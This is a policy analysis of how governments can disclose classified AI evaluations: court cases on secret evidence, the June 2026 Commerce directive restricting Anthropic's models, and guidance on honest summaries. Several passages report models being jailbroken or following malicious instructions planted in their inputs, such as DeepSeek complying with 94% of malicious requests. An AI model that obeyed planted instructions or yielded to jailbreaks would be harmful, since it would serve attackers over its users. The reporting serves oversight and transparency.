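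| The agency proposes an order | The officials who will decide | The unclassified evidence, with a chance to reply |
| The developer sues | The judge, cleared court staff and government lawyers | The public part of the record, with redactions |
| The judge rules | The same people, and appeal judges if either side appeals | A public opinion, perhaps with passages removed |

The chance to reply comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The federal appeals court in Washington applied that guarantee to a national security order in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). CFIUS is a government committee that reviews foreign investment. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training range. President Obama ordered the company to sell them.

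Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure behind it. They ruled that the government should have told Ralls about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to show Ralls any classified evidence. The court left the order in place, and the two sides settled in 2015.

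Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the same court in August, reached a similar result for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Secretary of Defense had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that because the listing damaged Hesai's reputation and had legal consequences, the Secretary should first have shown the company the unclassified materials and given it a meaningful opportunity to respond. An AI developer that officials publicly label as dangerous could make the same argument.

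The government can act first and explain later if it shows a specific need for speed. A general appeal to national security would not be enough, but officials would have a good case for acting at once if hackers were already using the model against power companies.

When the developer sues, government lawyers can give the judge a secret part of the record that the developer's lawyers are not allowed to read. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* filing because it comes from only one side. As in a FOIA case, the other side cannot point out mistakes in the secret pages.

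The usefulness of the developer's right to reply depends on what officials put in the unclassified evidence. Suppose they write that the model "took control of a corporate network". The developer could respond with its own tests, in which the model failed, but it would not know that the NSA's testers had given the model a stolen password, that the network had no active defenders, or that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. Officials could disclose those facts without revealing an attack technique, and the developer could then use them to argue that the test overstated the danger.

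Courts have not settled whether an order can stand when the unclassified evidence alone is too weak to support it. An Iranian opposition group challenged the State Department's decision to list it as a terrorist organisation, and the Washington court ruled on the case in 2010. The judges noted that they had never needed classified evidence to uphold such a listing, and left open whether a decision that depended on it would be constitutional.

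A developer might do better in California. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on the case of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have pursued ways to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. But the judges upheld the charity's designation because they decided that the error had not changed the outcome.

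A lawyer with a security clearance would be of limited help to an AI developer. The lawyer could read the NSA's score but would need permission to discuss it with the company's engineers. Without their help, few lawyers could tell whether the testers had set up the model properly. The judge could ask for a cleared technical expert, but the government would have to agree to give that person access.

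### The June 12 directive

In the closest real case, the government used a process with fewer protections. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter restricting foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

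According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of its security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. The company said that the technique in the report was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

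The government's supporters described something much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

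Outsiders could not settle the disagreement from these statements. Even Anthropic had to guess which report officials had relied on, so it could not be sure it was answering the right evidence.

Commerce issued the directive as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. There is no public evidence that a classified test prompted the directive, which came seven weeks before the NSA's benchmark was due, but officials could use the same kind of letter to enforce a classified result.

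The public learned the legal basis four days later, when Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet Commerce had restricted foreigners from every country without explaining which military-intelligence use it feared, and the published letter did not include its evidence.

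Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, according to the August letter from Senator Schiff's office. The senators also asked in the letter how companies could appeal.

### Legion's lawsuit and the limits on review

Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on June 23. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the directive had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada and the company asked a judge to set the directive aside. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another AI company, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs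 on Anthropic's advanced models*.

Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). That Act would also have been Legion's biggest obstacle. People can normally challenge a federal agency's decision as unreasonable, and the agency has to defend it from a written record, but the Act exempts export controls from those rules. A judge might therefore never receive the test behind an export order, even in secret.

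A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second kind of claim after the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the Washington appeals court required the company to show that officials had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, and found that it was unlikely to succeed.

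The best argument against the June directive is that letting people use Fable over the internet is not an "export". Users receive the model's answers, but never its source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Harvard Law Review noted that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train a rival model on enough of Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology.

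The argument about cloud services rests on the stronger reading of the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein observed that the House evidently thought the bill was necessary. But Legion would have needed to show more than that its reading was better. Under the Changji Esquel test, an order can stand even if officials are wrong on a debatable question of interpretation.

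Anthropic would have been better placed than Legion to bring a constitutional claim. It could have invoked *Ralls* because it received the order and had to withdraw its own product. Legion's loss was indirect, like that of the nursing-home residents in a 1980 Supreme Court case. The Court held that they had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying their home for care, because the government had acted against the home.

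No judge had to decide any of this. Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped its claims days after the news that the government had rescinded the directive.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let an American pursue his lawsuit over the No Fly List, a secret government list of people barred from flying, even though officials had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Commerce could likewise issue another letter, but a small company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit once it has its software back.

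### Criminal cases

The government has to disclose more if it wants to put someone in prison. Suppose prosecutors charge a company executive with lying to federal officials about what a model could do, and the NSA's test bears on whether the statement was false. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs how the court handles the result.

Prosecutors can file a private request with the judge to replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. The judge reads the original, but the defence may see only the replacement. Judges often let defence lawyers with security clearances read more. If the evidence will be used at trial, the replacement must give the defendant "substantially the same ability" to mount a defence as the original would.

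In the executive's case, an adequate summary might give the date of the test, the numbers of attempts and successes, and the help testers gave the model. It could leave out the flaws the model exploited. A summary that described the model only as "highly capable" would be inadequate, because the defence could not use it to show that the executive's statement was accurate.

If no summary is good enough and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charge or take a smaller step, such as excluding a witness's testimony. The government must therefore disclose the information or risk losing its case. The Act does not apply to civil lawsuits, so neither the developer nor the injured patient can force the government to make that choice.

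### The injured patient's lawsuit

The patient can first demand the developer's own tests. Her lawyers would normally see them, perhaps under a court order to keep trade secrets confidential. If some of the company's staff have learned the NSA's result, they cannot lawfully pass it on, and her lawyers may not find out that the company received it.

She can then seek the result from the NSA itself. The government would probably invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. It can do this even when both sides are private parties. The head of the responsible department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim.

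At this point the patient receives a public declaration that explains the danger in general terms. The judge may receive a more detailed, secret declaration and, in some cases, the test itself, but the jury sees neither the declarations nor the test.

If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the result, however badly the patient needs it. The patient can still use other evidence. Her expert could run a public test such as ExploitBench on the same model to help show what it can do, but that would not show what the developer knew when it released the model. If officials had warned the developer that the model was dangerous, the warning could be her best evidence of negligence, but it might be secret too.

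A secret result can also end the case. Suppose the NSA had found that the model could not carry out this kind of attack, and the developer needed that finding for its defence. Under the Washington appeals court's rule, a judge who concludes from the secret evidence that the defence would succeed must dismiss the lawsuit. The patient would lose because of a test that neither she nor her expert had examined.

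Courts have dismissed lawsuits against private companies on secrecy grounds. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. In 2010 the federal appeals court for the western states voted six to five to dismiss the case, before Jeppesen had answered the complaint.

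### *United States v. Reynolds* and the accident report

The modern state secrets privilege comes from a lawsuit over a plane crash. On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew members' statements.

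The Secretary of the Air Force refused, telling the court that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security. The government offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors instead.

The trial judge asked to read the documents alone, to see whether they contained secrets. When the government refused even that, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed.

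In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three. It held that judges must decide for themselves whether the privilege applies, and should examine the government's claim more closely when the other side strongly needs the evidence. But it also held that a judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger to military secrets. The Court considered the widows' need weaker because they could have questioned the survivors. The justices ruled without reading the report. The widows then settled for $170,000.

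In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through the internet. It mentioned the secret project without describing how the equipment worked, but it contained strong evidence of negligence. The Air Force had failed to fit heat shields intended to prevent engine fires, and the investigators did not consider the aircraft safe to fly.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2005. It reasoned that the officials had not necessarily said the report described the secret equipment, and that they could reasonably have feared revealing details of the B-29 or its mission during the early Cold War.

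That may clear the officials of lying, but it does not justify how the Supreme Court handled the evidence. The trial judge had proposed to read the report privately. If he had read it, he could have seen that the missing heat shields had nothing to do with the secret electronics, and he could have given the widows the passages about the shields.

A judge in the patient's case could make the same kind of distinction. An AI evaluation might contain both a classified attack and a statement that testers had warned the developer about weak safeguards. *Reynolds* discourages judges from insisting on reading disputed material privately but does not forbid it when the government's explanation is inadequate, and many judges have since read such material. The patient's lawyers should ask for the warning separately from the attack, so that the government has to justify withholding each.

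### Closed hearings in Britain

British judges can use secret evidence to decide a civil case, whereas the American privilege excludes it. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets a court hold a closed hearing for part of a civil case if disclosure would damage national security. The government can apply for one even in a lawsuit between private parties, so it could apply if the patient sued the developer in London.

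A party excluded from a closed hearing normally has a special advocate, an independent lawyer with security clearance who represents the party's interests. The advocate reads the secret evidence, argues for disclosing more of it and challenges the rest. The party can give the advocate information before the advocate reads the secret material, but after that the two may not discuss the case without the court's permission.

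In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the cases of AF and two other terrorism suspects. The government had put them under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The nine judges held unanimously that the excluded person must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If the case depends decisively on secret evidence, telling the person only general assertions is not enough, however convincing that evidence is.

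A developer facing a withdrawal order could argue for the same protection. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied the rule to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial markets. By that standard, officials would have to tell the developer roughly what its model had done in a secret test and under what conditions, not just that it had failed, even if this revealed something they would rather keep secret. If they refused, they could not rely on the result.

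The rule that a person must be told the gist of secret evidence does not cover every closed hearing. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance sued for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to the gist, distinguishing his claim for damages from cases about a person's liberty. The rule does not apply to deportation appeals either, because the European Convention's right to a fair trial does not extend to immigration decisions.

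The injured patient's claim looks more like Tariq's than AF's, so she might win or lose without learning why. She would at least have a special advocate in the closed hearing, which an American plaintiff would not. But special advocates have long complained that in practice they cannot call expert witnesses. If her advocate read that a model had succeeded in three of ten attempts, there would be no engineer to help the advocate judge whether the testers had run the attempts properly.

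## Writing a public summary

An agency that chooses to publish a summary of a classified evaluation has to tell readers what it found without revealing the attack techniques or test items. British officials face a similar problem when a court orders them to give one party the gist of secret evidence, though the public has no such right. An author can mislead readers by reporting a true result but leaving out the sample size, the safeguards or a colleague's objection.

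### From the full report to the public text

A sound procedure has six steps.

1. Start from the full report and copy all its findings into the draft before cutting anything. If officials start from a blank page, they choose what to include, and nobody can trace those choices later.
2. Remove only what needs protection, and use a less exact statement where one will do. "A flaw in widely used server software" can replace the name of the flaw, and a broad band can replace an exact score. Record for each cut whether the material is classified, a test item the agency wants to reuse, or a company's trade secret.
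3. Keep the doubts attached to every finding. If the full report gives "moderate confidence, because testers had only four days", the summary should include both the confidence level and the reason. Include dissents without names, in words the dissenters accept.
4. Describe what is missing and why, for example: "two pages on how the model got past one defence, classified until the manufacturer repairs it". List any tests whose results the agency has left out completely.
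5. Name the official who approved the text, and any company or White House office that asked for changes to it.
6. Correct the summary when findings change. Date each correction, explain whether it affects the conclusion, and keep the old version online.

The agency can also make later tampering with the full report detectable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, suggests cryptographic commitments for material that testers cannot release. The agency would publish a hash of the full report, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Anyone who later obtains the report can recompute the hash, and it will differ if even one word has changed. If the agency expects to declassify the report in parts, it should publish a hash for each part. A matching hash proves that the text is unchanged but does not show whether the test was good.

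### Minimum contents and STREAM

The best-developed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for developers' public reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The table compares it with a minimum list for classified evaluations.

| Item | What the summary should give | Does STREAM require it? |
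|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | The exact version, the test date and which safeguards were on | Mostly: version and safeguards |
| Risk area | The harm in question and who might cause it | Yes |
| Testers and time | The agencies or contractors, and the days they had | Partly: the people who wrote and graded the test, and the time staff had to weigh the results |
| Access | Whether testers had the model's weights, its tools and a version without safeguards | Partly: tools and safeguards |
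| Type of task | Multiple choice, simulated network, laboratory work and so on | Yes, with a sample question |
| Sample size | The number of tasks, attempts or people | Yes |
| Comparison group | Experts, people without the model, or older models | Yes, or a reason for having none |
| Result | A score or a range | Yes |
| Threshold | The result that would change the decision, and when officials set it | Yes |
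| Confidence | A margin of error and the main reasons for doubt | Yes |
| Disagreements | What reviewers disputed and how officials responded | Yes |
| Action | What the government and the developer did next | Partly: the developer's action |

STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government testing institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. This is a good rule for companies, but it does not work when the institute ran the test itself, because the institute would be confirming its own work.

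Before the standard existed, even the more open developers fell well short of it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included sample questions, for example, or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

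Reed and colleagues also found an example of why the type of task matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. The test's designers later used a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A summary with only the first pair of scores would have led readers to believe that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

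A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a poor test, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. The standard only ensures that readers have enough information to tell that the test is poor.

Proposals from 2026 fill some of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* covers whether testers ran evaluations that they never reported, which audiences received the results, and when. The timing would matter if a favoured security company learned of a weakness months before hospitals did. *Frontier Lag*, which examines how academic papers describe AI capabilities, offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI. The checklist is needed partly because developers usually change their models within weeks, so a product name alone may not identify what the testers used.

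*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI research conference apply these standards to any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous capabilities, whatever its main finding. Otherwise, authors could avoid the rules by reporting that they had found nothing alarming. Governments should adopt the same principle, since readers need at least as much detail to trust "we found no danger" as to trust a warning.

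### A trial with 40 people

STREAM's criteria do not cover human uplift trials, which compare people with and without an AI model, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on them. Summaries of these trials can easily go wrong, as a small invented example shows. Forty beginners attempt a laboratory task, and eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it.

An agency could publish this:

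> CAISSI tested Model A in a controlled trial with 40 participants and found no statistically significant uplift. The model does not meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons.

The first sentence is true. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, which means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%.

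The second sentence does not follow. The observed increase is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 8 points lower to 48 points higher. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly lowers the success rate, has no effect on it, or more than triples it. Since four people in the comparison group succeeded, the result would have been significant only if at least 11 of the 20 people with the model had succeeded. The testers would have needed about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 40%.

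An official who wanted to alarm the public could write that the model "doubled the success rate", which is just as true and just as misleading. A sound summary would look more like this, with the remaining details also invented:

> From May 4 to 15, CAISSI tested whether Model A helps beginners with one step in making a biological weapon. We used the April 28 version with the developer's filters switched off, and did not have the model's weights. Forty science students worked alone on a harmless substitute for that step. We chose 20 at random to use the model and the internet, while the other 20 had only the internet. Eight succeeded with the model and four without it. Our best estimate is that the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. We have low confidence in this figure because the trial was small, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points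 to a rise of 48. We had decided beforehand to recommend stronger safeguards for a rise of 15 points or more, and we cannot tell from this trial whether the model reaches that level. Five of our seven reviewers recommended release with the filters on, followed by a trial with 160 people. The other two wanted to delay release until after that trial. The government did not ask for a delay, and the developer released the model on June 1 with its filters on. We have left out the name of the step and the scoring guide because both are classified. CAISSI's director approved this text on June 3.

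This version is longer but reveals nothing that would help someone make a weapon. Readers can see that officials allowed the release even though the best estimate was above their own threshold, and can ask the officials why.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supports most of this approach. Its 33 guidelines include a template for stating the people and task, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison, and the limits of the finding. It also recommends grading the strength of evidence instead of labelling a result "significant" or "non-significant".

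It recommends a stricter standard for new claims, a p-value below 0.005, to prevent false positives, but this standard needs care in safety testing. In the invented trial, it would raise the threshold from 11 successes to 14. That makes sense for a company that claims its product helps people, but a government looking for danger has more to fear from missing a real effect than from a false positive. Officials who adopt the standard should never treat a result that misses it as evidence of safety.

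*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a real trial with a similar problem. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate.

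Hong and colleagues handled this well. They published the interval, reported that the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and combined the data to estimate a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but brought a modest benefit. The claim about completion is a little too firm for so few successes.

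The finding can change completely with the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% when they answered biology questions and wrote code on computers. It describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. Readers could draw either an alarming or a reassuring conclusion from a summary that reported "uplift in biology" without describing the task.

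*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that formal significance tests make no sense for these studies. It recommends that researchers describe how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators do not currently need a yes-or-no answer. Officials who must decide whether a model crosses a threshold do need one, but they should also describe how the model helps. A model that helps people order the right materials needs different safeguards from one that corrects their technique.

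### What CAISI and UK AISI have published

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek covered much more than its latest. In September 2025, CAISI compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, included results on security and censorship. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

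Other results in the announcement are harder to interpret. NIST wrote that agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. That could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%. CAISI also published a full report, where readers could look up the details. When the full report is classified, the public summary has to include the rates.

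The announcement also quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Officials are entitled to draw political conclusions, but they should publish them separately so that readers can tell which statements the testers stand behind.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro is much better on method. It gives token budgets, model settings and margins of error for its overall capability scores. It also explains that CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of tasks, and why it left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. It reported that the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, even though this did not support the claim of American dominance.

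But the May report has no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, and doesn't explain why. On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the missing censorship findings. He pointed out that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

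Khanna was right that CAISI's reporting had changed. In December 2025 CAISI still reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. The DeepSeek report of May 1 did not cover the subject. That report came out a month before Trump signed the June order, so the halt in publication that followed the order cannot explain the omission.

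In his letter, Khanna called this a "refusal to publish", which assumes that CAISI had results to withhold. CAISI may have stopped running the tests, and Khanna himself asked whether it would test future models for propaganda. If the May report had included a line such as "CAISI did not test for censorship", he would have known whether to object to the lack of testing or to unpublished results.

CAISI is also inconsistent about explaining changes. In its December report, it warned readers not to compare the new censorship scores directly with the earlier ones because it had added questions. But NIST's web pages for all three reports show an "updated" date later than the publication date, without describing what NIST changed. For the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, the update came one day after publication.

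The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI includes more of the minimum list than most government summaries do, but it has no threshold or resulting action, perhaps because neither government was deciding whether to allow the release.

UK AISI has also published results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported that five models from major developers, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple, were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Anonymous results are useful as a general warning, but customers and legislators can't use them to question a particular developer.

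### Government tests in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model and the tests behind its release. It may be the only place where the public learns that a government was involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company showed the government the models' capabilities before launch and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Readers learn what officials asked for, but to judge whether the request was reasonable, they would also need to know what officials found and what threshold they applied.

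OpenAI's later card for the same models has a good example of a short public finding. It says that two of the models can find vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by themselves, so they fell below "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. A government could publish a similar finding about a classified test without revealing any of the tasks.

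Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons are more secretive. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration was already testing Anthropic's models. Anthropic later announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The classifier's accuracy does not show how much the models themselves know about nuclear weapons.

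Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 said that the company did not publish the results of the government's nuclear tests, and that the testing agency shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it. A developer in that position cannot write an adequate summary, so the agency has to write one. A detailed verdict might confirm which of a model's answers were correct, so the agency could begin with the model version, the test dates, the number of testers and whether it asked for changes.

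Developers are ahead of NIST in recording corrections. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and two days later added a dated list of changes, including corrections to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

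The same warning applies to the statement in Anthropic's card for its 5.1 models that the company has "not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how many people looked and for how long. The card is more informative when it reports the unwelcome result that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

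### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the outcomes of security tests but keeps the details secret. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach a nuclear plant's safety equipment and simulate its destruction, while the plant's guards try to stop the team. Each year the NRC sends Congress a public report and a nonpublic one.

The closed report may be unclassified. In the cover letter for the 2025 results, NRC (2026) told legislators that it had no classified information to report that year. It marked the closed part "Official Use Only" and asked them to limit access to people with a need to know. An AI agency could likewise give Congress sensitive but unclassified details without applying the clearance rules that bar most congressional staff from classified material.

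NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these results for 2025:

| Outcome | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Effective | 30 |
| Marginal | 1 |
| Ineffective | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 0 |
| Cancelled | 3 |

The table accounts for all 36 exercises the NRC planned, two for each of its 18 inspections, so readers can check that none is missing. The report explains that bad weather caused two of the three cancellations and a lapse in government funding caused the third. It also gives the number of ineffective exercises for each year since 2018, which has never been above two. It leaves out the attack scenarios and does not identify the plants that did badly.

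Some of the definitions are more informative than others. In a marginal exercise, the guards stopped the attackers after they had simulated destroying part of a set of vital equipment but before they had destroyed all of it. An ineffective exercise is one in which the plant "did not demonstrate effective implementation of its protective strategy", so readers can't tell how far the attackers got. All the ineffective exercises since 2018 led to findings of "very low" security significance, and readers could judge whether that rating made sense if they knew how far the attackers had got.

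An AI agency could publish a similar table each year, listing the numbers of models it tested, models above the threshold, releases it asked companies to delay, and tests that failed or never took place. CAISI's announcement of "more than 40" evaluations gave only the total. The method protects secrets less well when the numbers are small. Reporting two ineffective exercises among 18 sites does not identify a plant, but if an agency tested three models and one crossed the threshold, people in the industry could probably guess which one. The agency could combine two years' results or wait to publish until all three models were on sale.

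Counts can also change because the testing has changed. The NRC recorded 48% fewer security findings of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, but carried out only 10% fewer inspections. It attributed part of the drop to a change in how it inspects, so readers know not to treat all of it as an improvement in security.

In a bigger change, the NRC plans to stop running the mock attacks itself after 2028 and instead observe one exercise that each plant conducts. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) argues that this will let plants bias the tests in their own favour. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security.

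History supports him. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants and 27 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry pressed for an end to the testing programme, and the NRC cancelled it that summer. The leader of the test team filed a formal dissent, which senior managers rejected. The NRC restored the programme only after staff took their concerns to the press. When plants run their own exercises, a fall in the number of ineffective exercises could mean that the guards have improved or that the attacks have become easier. The NRC should therefore start a new table for those results rather than add them to the series that began in 2018.

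## Judging whether a summary is enough without the material behind it

Whether a summary is enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it. People who live near a nuclear plant can learn from the NRC's annual table that guards rarely fail the mock attacks, but a security engineer can learn almost nothing from it about whether those attacks were realistic.

Suppose the NSA publishes this about an invented model:

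> In September we tested whether Model B could break into a defended company network without human help. It failed in all ten attempts. We did not ask the developer to delay its release.

### Five uses for one summary

A hospital's security manager reads such statements for warnings. If the NSA had reported that Model B could break in through a particular kind of server, the manager could act without seeing any proof, because installing an update a week early does little harm even if the NSA is wrong. Reassurance requires more trust, because the manager would respond by doing less, perhaps postponing an upgrade, and a mistake could shut down the hospital. Ten failures are also weaker evidence than they may seem, since the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from zero to 31%.

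Voters judge officials more than they judge models, and one statement about one model is little help in doing that. They need the rule that officials applied, the decisions officials made under it, and comparable figures for other models and earlier years. A series of summaries can provide all this without disclosing any test items. The summaries have to appear before the election or congressional vote they are meant to inform.

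If Model B had succeeded and officials had asked for a delay, its developer might have wanted to contest the decision. To do so, it would have needed to know roughly what the model did and under what conditions. British judges required a similar level of detail in the case of AF. A public summary will rarely contain that much, but officials can give the company a fuller one in private.

Scientists can't repeat the experiment from any summary, because they would need the tasks, the simulated network, the settings and the logs. They can use the summary to design a public test of the same skill and compare the results. If Model B completed a similar public range in four of ten attempts, they would have good reason to doubt the NSA's result, although they could not tell which test was flawed.

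A summary is least useful for exposing official failure, because the people who failed may have written it. If the testing software had crashed in six of the ten attempts, the NSA's statement could have been the same. In *Reynolds*, the plane really was on a secret mission, but the missing heat shields still stayed hidden for decades. Only someone who can read the logs and does not answer to those officials could discover the crashes.

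### Four premises behind the case for summaries

People who think a summary is enough usually assume that most readers need only the conclusion. Patients can reasonably take a medicine without reading the trial data because regulators and rival scientists have read it. The comparison supports giving most readers only a summary if some experts outside the company see the material behind it.

Another premise is that details could help attackers or, as with CAISI's private questions, spoil a test, but an agency can withhold the questions and still publish the results. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations, worked with CAISSI to build DualChem, a private set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company still gave overall results for roughly 30 models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best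 at about 67%.

An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks also defends secrecy on the grounds that it helps advisers speak candidly. This is a reason to withhold drafts and reviewers' names, but not the number of attempts or the fact that reviewers disagreed.

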